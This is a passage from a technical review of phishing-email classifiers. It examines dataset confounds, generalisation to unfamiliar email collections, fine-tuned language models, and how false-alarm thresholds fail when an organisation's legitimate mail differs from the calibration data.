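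Changing what the models had to learn made more difference. Alderete and colleagues also trained some of the small models to write a one-sentence reason after each verdict. With LoRA, this raised balanced accuracy on familiar prompts by 4 points and cut false alarms on the dangerous-sounding prompts from 66% to 29%. It also raised accuracy on the synthetic jailbreaks by 11 to 13 points, but the prompted model was still more accurate. Because the models wrote the reason after the verdict, it could not influence the verdict in use, so the improvement must have come from training.

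Replacing the reasons with one fixed sentence removed the gain on familiar prompts. Using reasons from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of that gain and cut the false alarms to 41%. The content of the reasons evidently mattered, but not all of the benefit came from explaining the particular prompt.

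## Phishing classifiers tested on email collections they were not trained on

Only a few public email collections are available for testing a phishing classifier on unfamiliar email. They differ in age, style and labelling, which makes a poor result on a new collection hard to explain. These differences can also make a poor classifier look good.

### The public collections

Most public email data is small or old. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) attributes this to privacy, since phishing arrives in personal and corporate mailboxes. Six collections recur in the research. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe Enron as formal office mail and SpamAssassin as much more varied. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes CEAS_08 as primarily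 a spam collection.

| Collection | Period | Contents | Meaning of the positive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | About 2000 | Messages from a mailing list for linguists, plus spam | Spam |
| Enron | Early 2000s | About 33,700 emails, roughly half of them legitimate office mail | Spam |
| SpamAssassin | 2002 | About 6,600 emails, including technical mailing lists, personal mail and newsletters | Spam |
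| CEAS_08 | 2008 | 39,154 emails, 56% of them positive | Mostly spam, some phishing |
| Nazario | 2004 onward | Phishing only | Phishing |
| Nigerian Fraud | 2004 onward | Letters promising a share of a fortune | Fraud |

Studies often merge these collections and label every positive email as phishing. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework* defends using spam data on the grounds that spam and phishing share persuasive language, urgency and deceptive intent. In *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud instead relabelled the positive emails in the older collections as spam and trained a classifier to distinguish legitimate email, spam and phishing.

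The results support separating spam from phishing. The full system combines a score for the text with scores for the links and headers. When the text score was the probability that an email was not legitimate, the system labelled 93.9% of held-out real spam as phishing. When the text score was the probability of phishing specifically, that fell to 3.6%, while overall phishing recall fell only from 90% to 88%. A two-label classifier trained on merged collections could therefore be good at finding unwanted mail but poor at telling dangerous messages from advertisements.

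Some data is unsuitable for other reasons. Ismail and colleagues' largest source had 365,448 messages and 12,477 label conflicts, which they settled by majority vote. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of false-alarm control, dropped a supposed phishing collection after an audit found that it was a set of test cases for weaknesses in email protocols.

### When the source gives away the label

Nazario contains no legitimate mail, so a developer who uses it must take the legitimate emails from somewhere else. If they come from Enron, all of the legitimate emails and none of the phishing emails were written at one company in the early 2000s. A classifier could then separate the two groups perfectly by recognising the names of Enron's staff and products, without learning anything about phishing. In use, it might flag every email from any other company. This problem is called a confound. An email's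 source and its malice vary together, so the test cannot show which one the classifier detects.

*AURA* (2026) presents a system for detecting email threats. One of its test sets, drawn from collections the system was not trained on, combines real phishing from 2015 to 2025 with legitimate Enron mail. F1 was 0.950 on this set, compared with 0.986 on familiar data, a loss the paper describes as modest. But the phishing is more than a decade newer than the legitimate mail, which could make the two considerably easier to tell apart than in a real mailbox, where both are recent.

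The results by year are more informative, because the legitimate mail comes from the same archive for every year. F1 was highest for phishing from 2017 (0.979) and lowest for phishing from 2025 (0.925). *AURA* links the decline to web addresses that look more legitimate and to messages written with the help of language models. That is plausible, but F1 could also have changed because some years contained more phishing than others.

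Using more recent phishing emails would remove the confound only if the legitimate emails came from the same period and similar mailboxes. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study* analyses 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, far more than the older collections contain, but a developer would still need legitimate emails to match. The emails were collected with the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. Testing on collections that contain both classes, such as SpamAssassin, is a partial remedy, although the two classes may have reached the collection by different routes.

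### Word counts on a held-out collection

Models without pretraining provide a baseline for judging pretrained ones. In *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026) tested logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, both using TF-IDF word counts, on the six collections in the table. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, F1 varied greatly from pair to pair. Results were steadier when they trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, with F1 between 0.82 and 0.90 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.89 for the support vector machine.

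Pooling probably helps because it makes some shortcuts less reliable. In Ling-Spam alone, the word "linguistics" is a good sign that an email is legitimate. Once the training set also contains thousands of legitimate emails from Enron and SpamAssassin that never mention linguistics, the classifier needs other features to recognise them, and features that work in five collections are more likely to work in a sixth.

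These F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much of each test set was phishing. A program that flagged every email would have an F1 of 0.72 on CEAS_08, not far below the lowest result, and 1.00 on a collection with only phishing, because it would have no legitimate mail to flag by mistake. If Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan used Nazario in its usual form, which contains only phishing, an F1 of 0.82 there would mean that the classifier caught about 70% of the phishing, but would not measure false alarms.

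Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also trained logistic regression and support vector machine models to identify which collection an email came from, with accuracies of 97.2% and 98.1% respectively. If a test takes all its phishing from one collection and all its legitimate mail from another, a model could reach similar accuracy by recognising the collection instead of detecting phishing.

A phishing classifier may not rely on an email's source even when that source can be recognised. To test whether classifiers did rely on it, Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan inspected the features with the largest weights and masked suspect ones. The classifiers depended partly on markers of particular collections, fragments of dates, header text and web domains. Some of these features, such as web domains, can both identify a collection and indicate phishing, so a developer who deletes them all may lose useful evidence as well as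 shortcuts.

A further set of experiments varied the share of phishing between training and testing. Classifiers trained on a high share kept their recall at a fixed threshold when phishing became rarer, but lost much of it when a limit on the number of alerts forced the threshold up. Classifiers trained on a low share missed much more phishing when it became common, although most of their alerts were correct. A recall figure from a balanced test set may therefore depend on more alerts than a security team could handle.

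### Pretrained models on the same kinds of email

The most direct way to measure the value of pretraining would be to repeat these tests on the same six collections with a pretrained model. Ahmed and Pourmoafi compared DistilBERT with a word-count model in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, but they pooled their collections before splitting them, so the training and test emails came from the same sources. DistilBERT was 99.0% accurate and the word-count model was 98.6% accurate. The word-count model made so few errors that the test could hardly have shown a large benefit from pretraining, and the test did not measure how either model would do on a new source.

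*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework* tested DistilBERT on a different collection, CEAS_08, but it also altered characters in the emails to imitate typing errors and disguised words. Any loss of accuracy would therefore combine the effects of the new source and the altered text.

Bobe and colleagues studied much larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. They first measured zero-shot performance by asking each model to answer "SPAM" or "LEGIT". They then used LoRA to fine-tune one copy of each model on Enron alone and another on Enron, SpamAssassin and a newer collection they call Modern Phishing.

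A third copy received chain-of-thought training, so it learned to write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning consisted of warning signs, such as threats or requests for credentials. The F1 scores below are averages over the two labels, weighted by the number of emails with each label.

| Training | Test emails | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | SpamAssassin | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.702 |
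| None (zero-shot) | Modern Phishing | 0.519 | 0.397 | 0.568 |
| None (zero-shot) | Enron | 0.441 | 0.471 | 0.478 |
| None (zero-shot) | Combined | 0.588 | 0.502 | 0.705 |
| Enron only | Enron | 0.783 | 0.597 | 0.809 |
| All three collections | Combined | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.838 |
| All three, with chain of thought | Combined | 0.727 | 0.705 | 0.757 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma generalises well when its training data are diverse, whereas Llama cannot integrate diverse data. They base the claim about Llama on its score, which fell from 0.783 when it was trained only on Enron emails to 0.665 when it was trained on three collections. But the first model was tested only on Enron emails and the second on a mixture of all three collections, which may have been harder to classify.

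The study was designed to test both versions on every collection, but the results include no score for an Enron-only model on SpamAssassin or Modern Phishing. Gemma's training data included all three collections, so its 0.913 is also a score on familiar sources. None of the fine-tuned models' scores therefore measures performance on an unseen collection.

Only the zero-shot scores come from models that had no labelled examples from the test collections, and these scores are weak. About half the Enron emails are spam, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. Llama reached 49%, Gemma 50% and Mistral 56%. The prompt did not define spam, and any answer that did not start with one of the two labels counted as an error, so the format may be part of the problem. Still, general knowledge from pretraining was not enough to make these models useful with this prompt.

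The best model had an F1 of only 0.809 even after fine-tuning on Enron. Hamid and colleagues' word-count model was 98.5% accurate on a merged collection that includes Enron. The tests are not identical, but such a large gap suggests a problem with the fine-tuning or the data. Bobe and colleagues used one configuration for all three models and reported one score for each combination of model and training set. The differences they attribute to architecture could therefore be due to chance or to how well that configuration suited each model.

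#### Problems with the data and the scores

The Modern Phishing collection includes emails labelled legitimate, although the study describes it as all phishing. If every email were labelled phishing, every "SPAM" answer would be correct and precision would be 100%, but zero-shot precision was between 51% and 63%. When the study used the fine-tuned Gemma model to look for labelling errors, the model also classified 4,038 emails labelled legitimate as spam with high confidence. These emails alone make up more than a fifth of the 18,634 in the collection.

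Across the three collections, Gemma's predictions conflicted with the labels in this way for 18% of emails. Bobe and colleagues treat these as possible labelling errors and say that people would need to check them. Some clearly are errors, such as a "Nigerian" scam letter labelled legitimate in SpamAssassin. But the same model had an error rate of 9% on the combined test emails. The two results are hard to reconcile, because a model's predictions should not conflict with the labels in its training data twice as often as with those of unseen emails from the same sources.

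The makeup of the combined test set is unclear. Zero-shot Mistral was 70.9% accurate on it but no more than 66.5% accurate on any single collection, and Gemma also did better on the combined set than on any one collection. A model's accuracy on a mixture cannot be higher than its best accuracy on any of the parts, so either the combined set was not a mixture of the three individual test sets or some of the figures are wrong.

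Chain-of-thought training lowered F1 by 21 points for Gemma and by 8 for Mistral, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same collections. It raised Llama's F1 by 6 points, although the study describes Mistral as the only clear beneficiary. Llama also had an odd combination of 99.9% precision and 57% accuracy. Most likely, it gave no recognisable verdict on about 43% of the emails and was almost always right about the rest. If so, its main failure was in following the answer format. But it would also have agreed almost perfectly with labels that the study describes as unreliable, which would be surprising.

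Bobe and colleagues also examined individual mistakes using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a classification. Gemma classified a computer security publisher's newsletter as legitimate, although it was labelled spam. Words like "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers infer that the model had learned to associate a formal, professional style with legitimate mail, as the Enron data would encourage. That fits the evidence on shortcuts, but a few selected examples cannot show how often it happens. Calling this classification an error is also questionable, since many recipients would consider the newsletter legitimate.

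### A rise in recall from 0.8% to 87.3%

Ismail and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT as a text classifier to detect phishing. The first version did very well on held-out emails from the same mixture of data it was trained on, but it missed almost all real phishing from outside that mixture. The researchers then rebuilt the training set.

| | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing recall, familiar mixture | 98.6% | 97.8% |
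| False-positive rate, familiar mixture | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Recall on held-out real phishing | 0.8% | 87.3% |

The first version had the same pretraining as the final one, so pretraining did not prevent the failure. The first version may have learned to treat an old or old-fashioned style of email as a sign of spam, because most of the dedicated spam examples came from old collections. The real phishing emails date from as early as 2004, so this shortcut would have caused it to label many of them as spam, which this measure counts as missed phishing.

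One change was to cap the number of emails from each source. Fine-tuning adjusts the model after each small batch of examples, here 32, so a very large collection can dominate training. If a developer draws batches at random from a collection of 365,000 emails and another of 2,100, only about one batch in six will contain any email from the smaller collection. If the larger collection is capped at 20,000, the average batch will contain three emails from the smaller one.

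The researchers also paired difficult phishing emails with nearly identical legitimate ones. In an invented example, the phishing email might say "Your payroll details are out of date. Reply with your bank account number", and the legitimate one "Your payroll details are out of date. Please visit the HR office". Both open with the same sentence, so the model has to use the request to tell them apart. Examples that broke a shortcut had a similar effect in experiments by Warstadt and colleagues.

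Pairing has a limit in this system because the software removes links and email addresses before the text reaches the classifier. Ismail and colleagues found that the remaining errors were concentrated in understated business messages, where the evidence of phishing was in the sender or the link. Catching more of these messages from the text alone meant blocking a similar amount of legitimate mail, so they left them to the parts of the system that examine links and senders.

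They also added noise to the characters of about a quarter of the phishing emails and a twelfth of the legitimate ones. In about a sixth of the phishing emails, they replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, as in "p4ssw0rd". The noise makes a model less likely to rely on exact spellings. But with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, about three out of four emails with added noise are phishing. The model could learn to treat typing errors as a sign of phishing and misclassify legitimate emails that contain them.

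The researchers' most important change may have been to move about 85% of the real phishing collections into the training set, keeping the remaining 369 emails for testing. That implies the training set had about 2,100 real phishing emails, roughly 1% of its 188,000 examples. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, even smaller shares changed which rule the models learned.

The two recall figures therefore measure different things, because real phishing was a largely new source for the first version, while the final version had trained on other emails from the same collections. Ismail and colleagues kept related messages together when they split the data, identifying each campaign by its subject line and first hundred characters, so near-copies of training emails should explain little of the result. The 87.3% measures performance on new campaigns from familiar collections, and part of the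 improvement comes from having trained on those collections.

The comparison covers only the first and final versions, so the size of that part is unknown. A version with the real phishing but without the caps, pairs and noise would show the effect of coverage. A version with those three changes but without the real phishing would come closer to measuring generalisation. The final version's name, cycle-12, suggests many rounds of revision. If the researchers used the 369 emails to choose between rounds, the final recall is somewhat inflated.

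It is still sensible for an organisation to add saved examples of the phishing it receives to the training set, though this protects less against attacks unlike those examples. Recall on phishing also doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether the alarm threshold will suit a new organisation's legitimate mail.

### Holding out a whole kind of scam

A classifier can do well on a held-out collection without being tested on a new kind of fraud, because the collection may contain the same kinds of scam as the training data. A fake password notice from 2024, for example, may read much like one from 2008. Scenario-level hold-out is a stricter test because it excludes a whole type of scam from training. Researchers could, for instance, remove every fake invoice from the training data and then test the classifier on fake invoices.

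The test would also need genuine invoices. A classifier trained without any invoices might flag every invoice, genuine or fraudulent. It would then have perfect recall on the new scam but be useless to an accounts department.

Recent phishing emails suggest that this kind of shift could be difficult for classifiers. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study* found that an attack's theme influences what the email asks the recipient to do and whether it impersonates someone. Leaving a theme out of the training data can therefore remove a typical combination of these features as well as the theme's vocabulary. For example, a model trained on fake password notices may learn to look for a link to a login page, which a fake invoice does not need.

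Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan's test on the Nigerian Fraud collection comes close to a scenario-level test, because the collection is devoted to one family of scams. But the other five collections may contain the same scam. For example, the training data would still include the "Nigerian" letter that Bobe and colleagues found in SpamAssassin, labelled legitimate. A proper scenario-level test needs every email to be labelled by type of scam.

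Ismail and colleagues applied a similar principle to the last stage of their system, which combines the scores for text, links and headers. They first used ordinary five-fold cross-validation to compare several ways of combining the scores. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a combiner built from decision trees caught 99% of phishing, while a weighted average caught 63%. They then grouped related families of synthetic emails by how the attack worked, and scored each email with a combiner that had not been trained on its group. The trained combiners lost their advantage, because they had mostly memorised the families.

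A simpler method worked better. It converts each score into a probability and combines the three as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), so text, link and header probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0 give 0.85. With this method the system caught 88% of phishing at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. However, the researchers did not retrain DistilBERT for each group, and its training data may have overlapped with the real phishing in this test, so the result applies to the combining step and not to the language model.

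## False alarms when an organisation's legitimate email differs from the training data

An organisation needs legitimate emails to set a phishing classifier's alarm threshold, but it may not be able to use its own. Privacy rules can stop a hospital, for example, from collecting and labelling its staff's mail, so the hospital has to use a public collection instead. In tests by Hakim and colleagues, classifiers set to flag 1% of legitimate mail raised false alarms on more than 20% of the legitimate mail in a newer collection.

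### The old mail and the new mail

In the main experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on phishing emails from Nazario and legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, which dates from 2002. One of their five random splits had 1,096 phishing emails and 2,864 legitimate ones for training, and another 409 legitimate emails for setting the threshold. A 1% limit on false alarms allows only four of those 409 to score above the threshold, so a few messages determine where it is set.

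The new mail came from DataPhish 2025, which Tóth, Bisztray and Dubniczky describe in *Constructing and Benchmarking* (2025). They collected phishing, spam and legitimate emails from personal and work accounts, added some from older public collections, and had language models reword them without changing the meaning. Hakim and colleagues used a version with 3,075 originals and three rewrites of each, or 12,300 emails in total, and left its spam out of the test.

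DataPhish, a 2025 benchmark, includes rewritten versions of its emails, so a random split left 96% of test emails with a relative (another version of the same email) in the training set. Each email has three relatives, and if 70% of the emails go into the training set, the chance that all three stay out of it is 0.3³, or about 3%. Hakim and colleagues used this random split in an earlier version of their study. In that split, a detector that compared emails with stored examples caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had a relative in the training set and 82.1% of those that did not. The second figure is uncertain because only 89 test emails, counting both phishing and legitimate ones, had no relative in the training set.

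They also found that about 602 of the 900 phishing emails in each DataPhish test set were near-copies of older training emails or belonged to the same families. For the main experiment they kept families together and removed these overlaps, which left about 300 phishing emails per split, from roughly 75 originals. The legitimate test emails came from at most about 190 originals. The results are therefore based on less independent evidence than the size of DataPhish suggests.

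### Twenty times the budget

The researchers compared their system, CyberCane, with three trained classifiers. Two used logistic regression, one on TF-IDF word counts and the other on embeddings from a pretrained model. The third was a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the same embeddings. It scored each email by its average similarity to the closest phishing emails in the training set, minus its average similarity to the closest legitimate ones.

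| Method | FPR on old mail | FPR on DataPhish | False alarms per 10,000 legitimate emails | Recall on DataPhish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.9% | 22.9% | 2,290 | 98.2% |
| Embeddings, logistic regression | 1.2% | 20.2% | 2,020 | 99.7% |
| Embeddings, nearest neighbours | 1.1% | 22.5% | 2,250 | 100.0% |
| CyberCane | 1.1% | 5.4% | 540 | 86.4% |

The budget allowed 100 false alarms per 10,000 legitimate emails, or 1%. Every method stayed close to this on held-out mail from the old collections, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The false-alarm rates on legitimate email unlike the training data are quite uncertain, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for logistic regression on embeddings is 14.8%.

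A cautious operator might set the threshold at the highest score of any legitimate email in the calibration set, so that none of those emails causes an alarm. At that threshold, the trained classifiers still flagged 8.9% to 13.6% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish. CyberCane flagged 1.2%, but its recall fell to 77.3%.

### Good ranking with the wrong threshold

The trained classifiers still ranked phishing above legitimate mail in most cases. AUROC on DataPhish was 0.977 for word counts, 0.984 for logistic regression on embeddings and 0.989 for nearest neighbours. Hakim and colleagues therefore attribute the false alarms to thresholds that did not transfer to DataPhish. They checked this by choosing new thresholds using the DataPhish labels, which an operator would not have. At an actual FPR of 1%, recall was 67.8% for word counts, 65.7% for logistic regression and 73.5% for nearest neighbours.

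Those figures support the diagnosis, but a better threshold would not have solved everything. When the researchers trained the nearest-neighbour classifier on DataPhish itself, it caught 91.6% of phishing at an FPR of 1.0%. The classifier trained on old mail was 18 points worse even with an ideal threshold. Some of that gap may exist because removing phishing that resembled Nazario changed the test set. But the classifier trained on old mail also seems to have been worse at ranking the highest-scoring emails, which AUROC barely reflects.

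Gutierrez, Villegas-Ch and Govea (2026), in *Cross-model evaluation of phishing detectors against LLM-generated emails*, found a similar pattern in the different task of distinguishing phishing written by people from phishing written by language models. When the model that wrote the phishing changed, F1 was 28 points lower on average, while AUROC stayed above 0.96. Choosing a new threshold using labelled examples from the new model cut the gap to 4 points. Their data contained no legitimate mail, so they could not measure false alarms on it.

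In Hakim and colleagues' study, the thresholds appear to have failed because the legitimate mail changed. When only the phishing changed, from human-written to machine-written, no method's FPR exceeded 1.2%. They also ran the opposite test, keeping Nazario's phishing and changing only the legitimate mail among three older collections. In four of the six combinations, even the better of the two logistic regression classifiers went well over its FPR budget, at 7.6% to 58.4%. This second test matters because three quarters of the legitimate emails in DataPhish are machine rewrites, so they represent a real mailbox imperfectly, while the older collections contain no such rewrites.

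### How CyberCane scores an email

CyberCane compares each email with a stored set of known phishing and never with legitimate mail. It first replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders, then computes an embedding of the remaining text. If σ₁ is the highest cosine similarity to any stored phishing email and σ̄ is the average of the three highest, the similarity score is

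n = 0.65σ₁ + 0.35σ̄

A set of fixed rules also gives points for warning signs such as urgent language, requests for credentials and shortened links. An email with five or more points counts as phishing straight away, though this happened to at most 0.1% of the emails in the public collections. For the rest, the final score is

r = max(n, 0.7n + 0.3p)

where p is 0.6 for an email with two to four points and 0 for one with fewer. The rules can therefore raise the score but never lower it.

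Suppose the message "Confirm the login details or we will lock this account" has similarities of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 to its three closest matches. Their average is 0.70, so n = 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.765. Mentioning login details adds two points, so p = 0.6. Combining the two gives 0.7 × 0.765 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.716, which is lower than n, so the final score stays at 0.765.

A genuine notice reads "Your password expires on Friday, please change it in the staff portal". With similarities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, n is about 0.48. The rules give the notice four points, for "password expires" and for mentioning a password, which raises its final score to about 0.52. A threshold of 0.55 would flag only the phishing email, while 0.50 would flag both. Legitimate mail from the public collection affects the outcome only by setting that threshold.

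### Which part of the design reduces false alarms

CyberCane differs from a word-count classifier in how it represents emails and how it then classifies them. Hakim and colleagues tested the two differences separately. Each cell gives the false positive rate (FPR) and then the recall on DataPhish, with thresholds set to allow a 1% FPR on the old mail.

| Representation | Learned from phishing and legitimate mail | Similarity to known phishing only |
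|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 22.9% / 98.2% | 4.5% / 79.8% |
| Embeddings | 20.2% / 99.7% | 5.4% / 86.4% |

Changing the decision rule cut false alarms by a factor of four or five. Replacing word counts with embeddings made little difference to false alarms, but it raised recall by almost 7 points under the phishing-only rule. The gain was much larger at the strictest threshold, where recall rose from 25.8% to 77.3%.

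The left column uses logistic regression and the right column uses similarity, so the columns differ in more than how they use legitimate mail. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a closer comparison because it also uses similarity, measured against both classes. Its FPR was 22.5%, compared with 6.0% for CyberCane without the fixed rules. This suggests that using old legitimate mail in the score was the main problem.

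An invented example shows why. The two-class score below is an email's similarity to known phishing minus its similarity to old legitimate mail. Each threshold is set so that 1% of the old legitimate mail scores above it.

| Email | Similarity to phishing | Similarity to old legitimate mail | Two-class score | Phishing-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mailing-list message | 0.35 | 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.35 |
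| New genuine delivery notice | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| New phishing email | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| *Threshold* | | | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The delivery notice crosses the two-class threshold mostly because it differs from the old mail. It still scores lower than the phishing email, so the ranking is correct. The phishing-only score doesn't depend on how unfamiliar the notice is, so the notice stays below the threshold.

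Pretraining alone did not prevent the false alarms. Logistic regression did slightly better with embeddings than with word counts in this experiment, but embeddings did worse than word counts with either of the other two sources of legitimate mail. Embeddings helped to recognise reworded phishing, and how well they did so depended on the pretrained model. Replacing CyberCane's commercial embedding model with a smaller one that runs locally reduced its FPR from 5.4% to 0.6%, but also reduced its recall from 86.4% to 60.8%.

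### When the calibration mail is too narrow

Hakim and colleagues repeated the experiment with legitimate mail from CEAS_08 and Ling-Spam. The table gives the FPR on DataPhish for a 1% budget.

| Source of old legitimate mail | Word counts, logistic regression | Embeddings, logistic regression | CyberCane | CyberCane, by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS_08 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| SpamAssassin | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
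| Ling-Spam | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% | 9.9% |

The two trained classifiers therefore produced 9 to 94 times as many false alarms as the budget allowed. At the upper end, the classifier blocked nearly all legitimate mail. CyberCane did better with every source, but with Ling-Spam it still produced 2,690 false alarms per 10,000 legitimate emails. Ling-Spam's messages come from a single mailing list for linguists and probably have so little in common with phishing that even the top 1% of their scores are low. Ordinary notices about accounts or deliveries can then easily exceed a threshold set at that level.

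The last column shows a version that also scores each stretch of about 500 characters separately and uses the highest score. The researchers designed it to catch phishing padded with harmless text, but it also brought false alarms closer to the budget. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points, depending on the source.

False alarms stayed low in the reverse direction. Methods trained and calibrated on DataPhish and tested on the three older collections had average FPRs of at most 0.9%, although individual splits reached 2.1%. A likely reason is that recent mail includes more genuine messages that look like phishing, which raises the threshold. However, a threshold can also be too high, and an FPR below the budget does not measure how much phishing gets through.

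A looser false-positive budget reduced the problem but did not remove it. At the smallest budgets the calibration sets could support, 0.28% to 0.43%, the better logistic regression classifier exceeded its budget by a factor of 15 to 151, and CyberCane by a factor of 3.2 to 57. At a 20% budget, the two had much more similar false-positive rates, but few organisations could tolerate so many false alarms.

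### Resetting the threshold without labels

An organisation that cannot label its mail may still be able to run a classifier on it and look at the scores. Hakim and colleagues tested a way to reset the threshold from these scores. The method assumes that the scores form two bell-shaped groups and that the lower group is legitimate mail. The operator fits two normal distributions to the scores and sets the threshold so that 1% of the lower distribution lies above it. If the lower group has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.30 + 2.33 × 0.08, or about 0.49.

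On DataPhish, this brought CyberCane's FPR down to 0.3% whichever old collection it had started from, with a recall of 62%. The trained classifiers improved too, but those that had started from SpamAssassin or CEAS_08 still flagged 5% to 10% of legitimate mail. CyberCane had no advantage in the tests among the older collections, where its FPR was between 1.7% and 3.9% and the best trained classifier's was between 0.2% and 3.4%.

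Hakim and colleagues recommend the procedure for any detector, but it may work less well on a real mailbox, where phishing makes up a far smaller share of messages than in their test data. If only 1% of messages are phishing, the procedure might split legitimate mail into two groups and treat the higher-scoring group as phishing, which would set the threshold too low. Even when thresholds were based on the true share of phishing, every method in their tests still had an FPR of 5.5% to 8.5% on DataPhish.

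Adding recent phishing emails did not make up for a lack of recent legitimate mail. The researchers gave CyberCane up to 50 labelled phishing emails from the new collection, and recall rose by less than one point. Retraining the other classifiers with the same emails did not bring them within the false-alarm budget. This result would be expected if the problem lies in the legitimate mail.

### Why statistical guarantees do not apply

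Some methods of setting a threshold, such as conformal prediction, come with a mathematical guarantee about the false-positive rate. Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration emails and the new email are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Emails drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition.

With 409 legitimate calibration emails and a 1% false-alarm budget, the conformal threshold is the fourth-highest score. A new legitimate email exceeds it only if it ranks among the top four of all 410 emails. If the emails are exchangeable and there are no ties, every rank is equally likely, so the chance of a false alarm is 4/410, just under 1%. This holds for any classifier, however poor. But if the new email comes from another organisation, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee does not apply.

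Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use conformal p-values to test whether a new example comes from the same distribution as a reference set. If a hospital calibrates on the SpamAssassin corpus, most of its legitimate mail does not come from that distribution. The test can therefore be right to flag a message as unfamiliar even when the message is not phishing.

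The conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the FPR of any particular threshold may be higher. Neyman-Pearson classification aims to keep the FPR of the chosen threshold below a limit with high probability. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed why this needs a stricter threshold than the lowest one that meets the limit on the available data. In a simulation with 1,000 datasets and a 5% limit, only about half of the classifiers that used this lowest threshold had a true FPR below 5%.

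Their method puts the threshold at the k-th lowest of n calibration scores. The probability that the true FPR exceeds the limit α is then at most

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

For 409 emails and a 1% limit, v(k) is 8.4% at the second-highest score and 0.99⁴⁰⁹, or 1.6%, at the highest. An operator who wants 95% confidence must therefore use the highest score as the threshold. Hakim and colleagues tried the same cautious rule, and the trained classifiers still had an average FPR of at least 8.9%. The mathematics is sound, but Tong and colleagues assume that all legitimate emails are independent draws from the same distribution.

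Later work states more precisely which changes leave a guarantee valid. The guarantee in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) holds if phishing becomes more or less common, provided that the distribution of emails within each class, phishing and legitimate, stays the same. CyberCane's experiments violate that condition. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) address such changes in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*. They point out that a classifier can meet the false-alarm limit on the old harmless examples and break it on the new ones. Their solution combines old and new data, but needs labelled examples from the new setting.

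Weighting the calibration data can help under covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested this on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, using prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the researchers changed the mix of test conditions, the intervals contained it only 82.2% of the time. Giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new conditions raised this to 90.8%. However, the researchers had created the shift themselves and knew the exact weights. In practice, an operator would have to estimate the weights from a large amount of unlabelled data.

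Weighting also reduces the amount of usable evidence. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example. If 400 of 409 old emails look nothing like the hospital's mail and get a weight of 0.1 each, while the other nine get a weight of 20 each, the effective sample size is 220² / 3,604, or about 13 emails. That is far too few to estimate a 1% false-positive rate.

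*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses weights to limit the loss of reliability when data drift over time, for example by favouring recent observations. This could suit an organisation that already has a stream of its own labelled mail, but it offers little to one that has only an archive from elsewhere.

The more direct solution is to label some of the organisation's own legitimate email. By Tong and colleagues' formula, 95% confidence that the false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1% requires at least 299 legitimate emails, with the threshold set at their highest score. With 1,000 emails, four may score above the threshold, so it can be lower. If this email is also available for training, there is less reason to use CyberCane's phishing-only rule. When Hakim and colleagues trained and tested on DataPhish, logistic regression on embeddings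 caught 93.6% of phishing at an FPR of 1.6%, compared with 87.0% at 1.4% for CyberCane.

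## Phishing messages written or rewritten by language models

Changes in legitimate mail caused most of the trouble in CyberCane's main experiment. Phishing is changing too, because attackers now use language models to write or reword it. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of machine-written phishing, cites an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. That figure may include emails that a person wrote and a model only polished.

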